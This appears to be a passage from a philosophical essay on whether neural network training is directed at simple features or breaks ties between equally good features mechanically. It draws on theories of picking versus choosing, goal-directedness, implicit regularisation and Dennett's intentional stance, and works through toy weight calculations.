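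Like the formula for mutations, this formula multiplies two ratios, but neither ratio compares how far the features can reduce the loss. Either feature can reduce it to zero. If we count the learning rates and the rule that turns weights into outputs as supply, then supply alone determines which feature the network relies on more.

This separation is less clear with the log-loss, because a more vivid ground is then both easier to learn and gives a lower loss. In the RNA simulations, the number of sequences that fold into a shape likewise affected both how soon the shape appeared and how well it withstood mutation. Schaper and Louis could distinguish these effects because withstanding mutation matters mainly at high mutation rates.

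Hidden layers make it even harder to separate supply from selection. In the gradient starvation example, where the network multiplies shape by two small weights in succession, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight depends on the current value of the other. Shape becomes easier to learn as the weights grow, and they grow because using shape lowers the loss. A population also brings new folded shapes within reach as it drifts between sequences that fold in the same way, but unlike the growth of the weights, that drift does not depend on whether the new shapes would be useful.

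### Whether simplicity bias belongs to selection

When two features have exactly the same score, selection by score cannot explain why a network prefers the simpler one, just as it cannot explain the symmetry of the 16-tile shapes. When the simple feature also gives a lower loss, selection may contribute to the preference. Researchers could measure how much it contributes only by varying how easy the feature is to learn while keeping that loss the same, which they can do in a linear network by changing the learning rates.

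The best evidence that simplicity bias can work against selection by score comes from cases where the simple feature scores worse. For example, in Shah and colleagues' noisy-feature experiment, the smallest network relied on the linear feature even though this lowered its training accuracy. This resembles the arrival of the frequent, because training settled on an easy solution when a better one existed.

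The resemblance is incomplete because the RNA population had to cross a barrier to reach the fitter shape, and nobody has shown that a similar barrier held this network back. In image data where the cues are equally predictive, Scimeca and colleagues found low-loss paths along which a network could change cues, but the loss does almost nothing to drive that change.

"Supply" literally describes random sampling, but it is only an analogy for gradient descent, which has no stock of finished variants to choose from. Gradient descent does select, in the sense that it favours lower loss, but the preference for simplicity need not come from that selection.

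## Whether breaking a tie amounts to choosing a target

Even if selection by score does not produce the preference for simple features, training could still be directed at them in some other sense. People often face options that serve them equally well, and philosophers have distinguished several ways a person can end up with one.

### Choosing, picking and mechanical tie-breaking

In "Picking and Choosing" (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser held that people *choose* an option when they take it because they prefer it to the others, and merely *pick* it when they have no such preference. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, says that people often pick when they shop for groceries and even when they vote.

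In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit describes a bowl of sweets that all look the same to you. You may take only one, and you would rather have one than none, but you have no preference among them. If choosing means choosing for a reason, and a reason requires a preference, you cannot choose a particular sweet. She cites Leibniz, who wrote that "in things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice".

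Something still causes your hand to close on one particular sweet. According to *The Concept of Picking*, an agent whose reasons don't single out an option has to rely on a causal process unrelated to reasons. Picking therefore involves an agent who wants one of the options but doesn't care which, and a cause that settles which one the agent gets. Such a cause can also operate where there is no agent. *Mechanical tie-breaking* occurs when a cause that doesn't depend on how anyone ranks the options settles which of them results.

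A well-known example is Buridan's ass, a hungry donkey standing halfway between two identical bales of hay. The donkey picks the left-hand bale if it walks to it, and neither picks nor chooses if it starves. *Don't Be an Ass* (Champagne, 2015) describes an older version by the philosopher al-Ghazali, in which a man faces two equally tempting dates. Al-Ghazali concluded that people must have a power to differentiate between two similar things. Leibniz thought instead that small, unnoticed perceptions always tip the balance, and the social theorist Jon Elster suggested that one option may simply be more noticeable.

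Champagne objects that adding a hidden influence of this kind turns picking into choosing, but by the 1977 definition it need not. Sunlight on the left-hand bale could make the donkey turn left without making it prefer that bale. If the sunlight moved to the other bale, the donkey would turn right and be just as satisfied. Similarly, in an exact tie, the vividness of the ground in the cow and camel photographs affects which feature the network comes to use without making that feature more useful.

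Two friends who both dislike driving might choose to let a coin toss decide who drives. The coin then breaks the tie mechanically. If the loser asks for another toss, the loser was not indifferent to the outcome.

Alphabetical order is a more instructive case because it shows that a tie-break can be perfectly reliable and still be mechanical. Suppose a committee always appoints whichever of two equally qualified applicants comes first in the alphabet. Adams will beat Baker every time, but the committee does not prefer Adams, and Baker would get the job if her name were Abbott.

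Suppose a ten-metre track has two basins. A ball released on the first eight metres rolls into a wide basin whose floor is one metre above the ground, and a ball released on the last two metres rolls into a narrow basin at ground level. If we release the ball at random points, it ends up in the wide basin 80% of the time, even though the narrow basin is one metre lower. This happens because of the track's shape, not because the ball prefers the wide basin.

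A network in training does not quite fit the description of picking, either. Someone with the bowl of sweets is allowed only one, but a network can use both features, as the two-weight network did when it started from zero and gave each feature half the weight. Picking also requires indifference, and only something that could have a preference can be indifferent, which rules out a stone placed between two bales of hay.

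### The argument that the simple feature is a target

The case for regarding the simple feature as a target can be set out in three premises:

1. Training leads to the simple feature from many random starts and in different architectures.
2. It does so even when the simple feature costs accuracy.
3. A process that reaches an outcome reliably and at a cost is directed at that outcome.

The first premise has good support within limits. For example, in each of Scimeca and colleagues' ordinary training runs, all 100 networks relied on the same cue. But networks don't settle on the same feature in every data set. Shah and colleagues' networks used 5-slab features only when no linear feature was available. The target would therefore have to be something like "whichever feature is easiest here", as the swap test also suggested.

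The second premise rests on networks that used a 95% predictive feature when others were 100% predictive. Accepting a disadvantage is good evidence of a goal when whoever accepts it would prefer to avoid it. A woman who walks a mile in the rain, past two bakeries to reach a third, probably wants the third bakery's bread, because she would prefer to stay dry. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the networks lost accuracy mostly on new data, which had no effect on training. Only the smallest network lost much training accuracy, so only that network supports the second premise well.

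The third premise is false as stated. The ball on the track usually stops in the wide basin, a metre above the lower position, but it is not directed at the wide basin. Stopping there usually involves no sacrifice, because the ball could not have reached the lower position from most release points. The smallest network may have been in a similar situation, if gradient descent had no downhill route from its starting weights to a solution that used the slabs.

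### Persistence and alternative routes

Most theories of goal-directedness therefore require more than a reliable outcome. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) uses two signs of goal-directedness from earlier work by Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel. *Persistence* means returning to a path towards the goal after a disturbance, and *plasticity* means finding such a path from many starting points. A sea turtle heading for the beach where it hatched shows both. It corrects its course when a current carries it away, and it can start from almost anywhere in its range because the Earth's magnetic field guides it.

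A ball in a single round bowl also shows both, since it rolls to the bottom from any side and returns there after a push. To exclude such cases, Nagel added that a goal-directed system needs a separate mechanism to make the corrections, like the governor that keeps an engine at a steady speed. Babcock and McShea accept the ball as minimally goal-directed. They acknowledge that their theory may seem too broad, but argue that its explanatory advantages outweigh this.

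We can test for persistence in the two-weight network with the vivid ground and the squared gap as the loss, where training from zero ends with a shape weight of 0.2 and a ground weight of 0.4. If we then change the weights to 1 and 0.5, the output for a cow on grass rises to 2 and the loss rises from 0 to 1. More training brings the loss back to zero, but the weights end at 0.8 and 0.1, so the network now relies mainly on shape. If we change the weights to 1 and 0, the loss is still zero and training leaves the weights there. Training therefore restores low loss after a disturbance, but it doesn't restore the network's reliance on the ground.

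With the log-loss, the starting weights matter less, so the ground would eventually regain its influence. But using the ground also gives a lower loss than using shape in that case, so we would still expect this from a process directed at low loss.

Experiments on larger networks give the target view some support. When Scimeca and colleagues disturbed the weights of networks that relied on colour, further training usually brought them back to colour, and it often brought networks that relied on other cues to colour too. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) reports the theorist Francis Heylighen's proposal that a system is goal-directed to the extent that disturbances do not push it outside its basin of attraction, the set of states from which it returns. By that measure, training would be more strongly directed at colour than at orientation. Networks that relied on shape also survived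 small disturbances, so training would be directed at shape as well, though less strongly.

Heylighen also restricts the term to systems far from equilibrium, which need a continuing supply of energy. This excludes a ball that comes to rest. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* points out that it also excludes Lenia, a computer simulation whose moving patterns meet many of the classic criteria but have no explicit energy variable. Gradient descent has no such variable either, so under this restriction it would not be directed at anything, even low loss.

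The other sign, plasticity, is the ability to reach a target by alternative routes. When Shah and colleagues left out the linear feature, the network learned the slabs instead, and the loss still fell. This suggests that training is directed at low loss rather than at the linear feature, although removing a feature is a harsh test. A turtle whose beach has washed away must also end up somewhere else, but that doesn't show it was never heading for the beach.

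A fairer test is to leave the easy feature in the data and weaken its link to the label. Hermann and Lampinen did this with bit strings, and their network used the hard feature when the easy one barely predicted the label. The easy feature was still available, but using it would no longer have lowered the loss much.

Another way is to block only the usual route to the simple feature. The study that repeatedly blocked a network's strongest input directions did roughly this with digits and vehicles. For many rounds, the network learned finer and finer details of the digits before using the vehicles, which resembles a turtle swimming round an obstacle. But those details may still have been easier to learn than the vehicles. If so, a process that only follows the steepest available slope would have done the same.

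The answer can also depend on where we draw the boundary of the system. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) argues that whether a physical system shows goal-directed behaviour depends on what we define as the agent. Suppose a developer finds that a network labels cows on beaches as camels, adds photographs of cows on beaches, and repeats this whenever the network fails. The developer and the training program together will reach a network that uses shape, and they will do so from many starting points. Without the developer, the same program stops at a network that uses the ground under the animal.

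*A Matter of Time* (2026) distinguishes a machine's goal, which a designer assigns, from the basic goal of a living thing, which is to keep itself in existence. Low loss is an assigned goal. Reliance on the ground is neither kind of goal, since no designer asked for it and the training program would run just as well without it.

### The argument for mechanical tie-breaking

The opposing argument also has three premises:

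1. The objective does not separate the two features.
2. Nothing in the training process represents the two options or compares them.
3. Choosing requires a comparison.

It follows that training does not choose the simple feature, and that some cause without any relation to preference breaks the tie.

The first premise holds for an exact tie but not for every tie in accuracy, because the log-loss or a penalty on large weights may itself favour the simple feature.

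As for the second premise, gradient descent does calculate a slope for each weight. At the start of training with the vivid ground, the slope is −2 for the shape weight and −4 for the ground weight. But gradient descent changes each weight according to that weight's own slope, without comparing the two slopes or the finished networks.

Some training methods do contain such a check. In one form of coordinate descent, the computer finds the weight with the steepest slope and changes only that weight. With the vivid ground, it would first compare the slopes, 2 and 4, then change the ground weight, and continue in the same way until the weights were 0 and 0.5. This method compares the two slopes, but it seems no more like choosing than gradient descent does, since a program that sorts names also compares letters and we do not say that it chooses which name comes first.

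It therefore also matters what the process compares. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that a justified choice depends on how the alternatives compare *with respect to what matters in the choice*. In training, what matters is the loss, and the two finished networks have the same loss. Comparing slopes would be relevant only if speed of learning also mattered.

Chang's claim is about justified choices, though, and people also make unjustified ones. Some choices may not involve comparing the options at all. A tired traveller who takes the first clean hotel with a free room has arguably chosen it, even though she never compared it with the hotel round the corner. Gradient descent is a little like this traveller, because it can stop at the first solution with a low enough loss. But the traveller's standard only explains why she stayed at a clean hotel, and which clean hotel she stayed at depended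 on her route through the town.

The third premise is easier to defend if it says that choosing one option over another requires the outcome to depend on how the chooser ranks them. The argument still works with this premise when the features are exactly tied. It is weaker when a developer trains 20 networks and keeps the one that scores best on new photographs, because the outcome then depends on how the developer ranks the finished networks.

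### Rewriting the bias as a penalty

Someone who thinks the simple feature is a target can reply that the objective contains more than the written loss. Bartlett and colleagues use the term *implicit regularisation* for a preference that arises as a by-product of the training algorithm. An *explicit* penalty is a term that someone adds to the loss. Mathematicians can sometimes rewrite an implicit preference as an explicit penalty, which makes simplicity seem to have been part of the objective.

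In the network with the vivid ground, for example, every pair of weights that satisfies w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 has zero loss. Training from zero reaches (0.2, 0.4), the pair on that line with the smallest sum of squares, 0.20. Using the ground alone would give 0.25 and using shape alone would give 1. We could therefore describe training as finding all the solutions with zero loss and then taking the one with the smallest weights.

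But this description depends on the starting point. As Bartlett and colleagues explain, gradient descent on a linear problem of this kind converges to the solution closest to where it started. Starting from (0.8, 0), it ends at (0.84, 0.08), where the sum of squares is 0.71 and the network relies on shape. An accurate description would replace the penalty on large weights with a penalty on distance from (0.8, 0).

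If we instead add an explicit penalty to the loss, equal to 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights, training ends very close to (0.2, 0.4) from any start. It also returns there if we move the weights to (1, 0), whereas training without the penalty would leave them at (1, 0). The two procedures reach nearly the same weights when training starts from zero and we don't move the weights, but only the penalty keeps them small under other conditions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws the general distinction that a penalty changes the objective directly, whereas step sizes, starting weights and stopping times change the path through the space of weights.

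In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) estimate the equivalent penalty from a trained network. They assume that the final weights minimise the loss plus some unknown penalty. At such a minimum, the slopes of the loss and the penalty cancel, so measuring the slope of the loss gives the slope of the penalty.

For example, suppose we stop training the network with the vivid ground early, at (0.18, 0.36), where its output for a cow on grass is 0.9. The remaining slopes of the loss are −0.2 and −0.4. A penalty of λ times the sum of squared weights has slopes of 0.36λ and 0.72λ, which cancel the slopes of the loss when λ is about 0.56. Training to the end with that penalty would give exactly the same weights. If we had stopped a little later, at (0.19, 0.38), the equivalent λ would be about 0.26. Someone who stops training because they have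 run out of time has not adopted a preference for small weights, let alone one that halves between these two points.

Rudoler and colleagues call the combined objective hypothetical, because the network trains on the loss alone. To test an estimated penalty, they propose replacing the aspect of training that caused the bias with the penalty and checking whether retraining gives the same weights. They note that matching weights would show that the two methods are functionally equivalent on the training set, but not necessarily that the original training used the penalty.

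Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, rewrite gradient descent itself. Its steps have a finite length, so it drifts away from the smooth path that would follow the slope of the loss at every point. They showed that for moderate learning rates, its path lies closer to the smooth path for a modified loss:

modified loss = L(θ) + (η/4) × (sum of the squared slopes of L)

The extra term penalises steep regions and grows with the learning rate η. In one example, the network multiplies its input by two weights in succession. If their product has to be 1, the pairs (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) both fit perfectly, but for the same remaining error, the extra term is about eight times as large near the second pair. Consistent with this, larger learning rates led to solutions with smaller weights.

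This effect is real, and Barrett and Dherin also found that deliberately adding the term to the loss could improve accuracy on new data. But the term does not make simplicity part of the objective in the sense the objection requires. Barrett and Dherin point out that the original and modified losses have the same global minima, because every slope is zero at a minimum and the extra term vanishes. A network that perfectly fits the cow photographs using the ground would still tie with one that perfectly fits them using shape. The modified loss therefore helps explain which solution training reaches, but it does not rank one solution above the other.

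Other biases cannot be rewritten as a penalty on the weights. Vardi and Shamir (2020) proved this for a single ReLU neuron in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*. If a function of the weights correctly predicted which zero-loss solution training reaches on every data set, it would have the same value for all nonzero weights, so it could not distinguish one nonzero solution from another.

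One of their examples has three training inputs, the last of which contains an adjustable number. The smallest weights that fit the data are (5, −1, 0) whatever that number is. Training reaches those weights when the number is 0, but the third weight ends at about −0.04 when it is 1 and at about −0.21 when it is 5. A penalty on the size of the weights still approximates the result of training, because training never reaches weights more than twice as large as the smallest that fit.

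An exact rewriting might still be possible if the penalty could depend on the training data as well as the weights. Vardi and Shamir suggest looking for a penalty that depends on the data in some simple way. They note that without this restriction, one could trivially define the penalty as 0 for whatever weights training produced and 1 for all others. One could define a penalty for the ball in the same way, with 0 for wherever it stops and 1 for everywhere else.

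Describing training as minimising complexity may still be more accurate than describing it as minimising the size of the weights. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, proved that in some matrix factorisation problems, implicit regularisation drives every standard measure of size towards infinity. They suggest that training in these problems is better described as minimising rank, a measure of complexity. This would usefully summarise where training ends up, but to show that low rank was a target, researchers would also need to find that training restores it after a disturbance that leaves the loss unchanged.

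### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would not have accepted a sharp contrast between a useful description and a real goal. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described a strategy for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and assuming that it will act accordingly. For instance, the easiest way to predict a chess computer's next move is usually to assume that it wants to win. Dennett thought that if this strategy predicts something's behaviour reliably and in detail, there is no further fact about whether it *really* has beliefs and desires.

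He thought some such descriptions were better than others. We could say that a lectern wants to stay at the centre of the world and believes it is already there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but we could have predicted that without the description.

"Training wants the simplest feature" does better than the description of the lectern. It lets someone guess, without simulating millions of updates, that a network will use colour in Scimeca and colleagues' pictures and digits in Shah and colleagues'. But it does not predict that changing the activation function can make a network rely more on photographs than digits, or that the two-weight network will keep using shape if we move its weights to (1, 0). "Training wants low loss" predicts fewer details but stays accurate in more of these cases. So even by Dennett's standard, low loss is the better candidate for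 the target.

Dennett's critics reject the standard. John Searle argued that we must distinguish real desires from behaviour that only looks *as if* it came from desires, since otherwise water running downhill would count as trying to reach the bottom. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds sensible conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous list. He argued that the machine would not be intelligent, because intelligence depends on how something produces its behaviour.

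The second premise of the argument for mechanical tie-breaking relies on an idea like Block's. On this premise, the lack of any internal comparison is evidence that training does not choose, whatever the pattern of results. Someone who agrees with Dennett can reject the premise as irrelevant, and would then have to decide between the two descriptions by how well each predicts what training does.

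### Engineers as choosers

Perhaps only the engineers, who have preferences, make a choice. They set the optimiser, architecture, learning rate and loss, and these settings determine which feature the network relies on. On this view, they choose the feature by choosing the settings.

Engineers often do not know how a setting affects the features a network uses. The optimiser Adam dates from 2014, and most engineers use it because it trains networks quickly. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) proved that, depending on its settings and the stage of training, Adam either penalises a measure of how steep the loss is or, more typically, hinders its reduction. An engineer who chose Adam's settings in 2018 could not have chosen them for that effect.

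By the 1977 definition, a choice depends on differences in the chooser's preferences. If an engineer prefers Adam for its speed, then the engineer has chosen a fast optimiser. Any effect on the network's use of colour belongs to the choice only if it contributed to the preference. Three cases illustrate the difference:

- Teney and colleagues designed an activation function so that a network would rely more on photographs than digits. They chose that effect.
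- An engineer knows that a network will probably rely on the background but keeps the usual settings because they are cheap. The engineer foresaw the reliance and accepted it without aiming at it.
- An engineer leaves every setting at its default and has never heard of shortcut learning. The engineer did not choose the reliance in any ordinary sense.

Moral philosophers commonly distinguish the effects that people intend from those they only foresee, and they hold people responsible for many effects of both kinds. They may also blame someone for not finding out about a risk. So if a program that relied on the background did harm, the engineer in the last case could be at fault, but the fault would be carelessness.

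Engineers also pick when their reasons are balanced. For example, an engineer who cares only about speed may find two optimisers equally good and take the one listed first in the software's menu. Ullmann-Margalit stresses that picking need not be trivial, since reasons can be balanced even when the consequences are large. In other cases, each setting has different advantages and none is clearly best overall. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) discusses hard cases of this kind, in which reasons support every option but don't settle which to take.

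As engineers learn more about these effects, they can choose more of them. *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025) analyses how an explicit penalty can adapt and control a network's implicit bias, including by changing the penalty during training. If an engineer used such a penalty to make a network rely on shape, that reliance would be the engineer's choice, while the training program would still be performing gradient descent.

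### Observations that would separate the views

Several experiments could distinguish a process directed at the simple feature from one that reaches it mechanically. In the table, colour is the simple feature and shape is the complex one.

| Experiment | Result if colour is a target | Result if the tie-break is mechanical |
|---|---|---|
| Move a trained network along a path of equal loss until it uses shape, then resume training | It returns to colour | It keeps using shape |
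| Slow the learning of the weights that respond most to colour | Training reaches colour through other weights | Training settles on shape |
| Keep colour in the pictures but remove its link to the label | The network still comes to rely on colour | The network stops using colour |

The first experiment needs a loss that can reach exactly zero and no explicit penalty on the weights. With log-loss, a return to colour might show only that colour gives a lower loss. Noise from small batches could also move the weights, so researchers would have to check whether the weights drift towards colour more often than chance would explain.

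In the two-weight network, the first two experiments give the mechanical result, because training stays at (1, 0) and a ground weight that learns slowly enough leads to reliance on shape. Large networks could behave differently, because they have many more routes to each feature. The third experiment would give the mechanical result wherever training is directed at low loss, and Hermann and Lampinen's results with bit strings already suggest this.

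It would be evidence of choosing if a training system predicted how a network that relies on colour and one that relies on shape would each perform, ranked them, and changed its updates when the ranking changed. Ordinary gradient descent has no component that does this, but a program that automatically searches for good training settings could have one.

The way engineers react when they discover which feature a network uses is useful evidence of whether they chose it. If they learn that the network identifies cows by the grass and immediately collect photographs of cows on beaches, they had not chosen the grass. They probably had chosen it if, before training, they tested several optimisers on such photographs and kept the one that made the network rely on grass.
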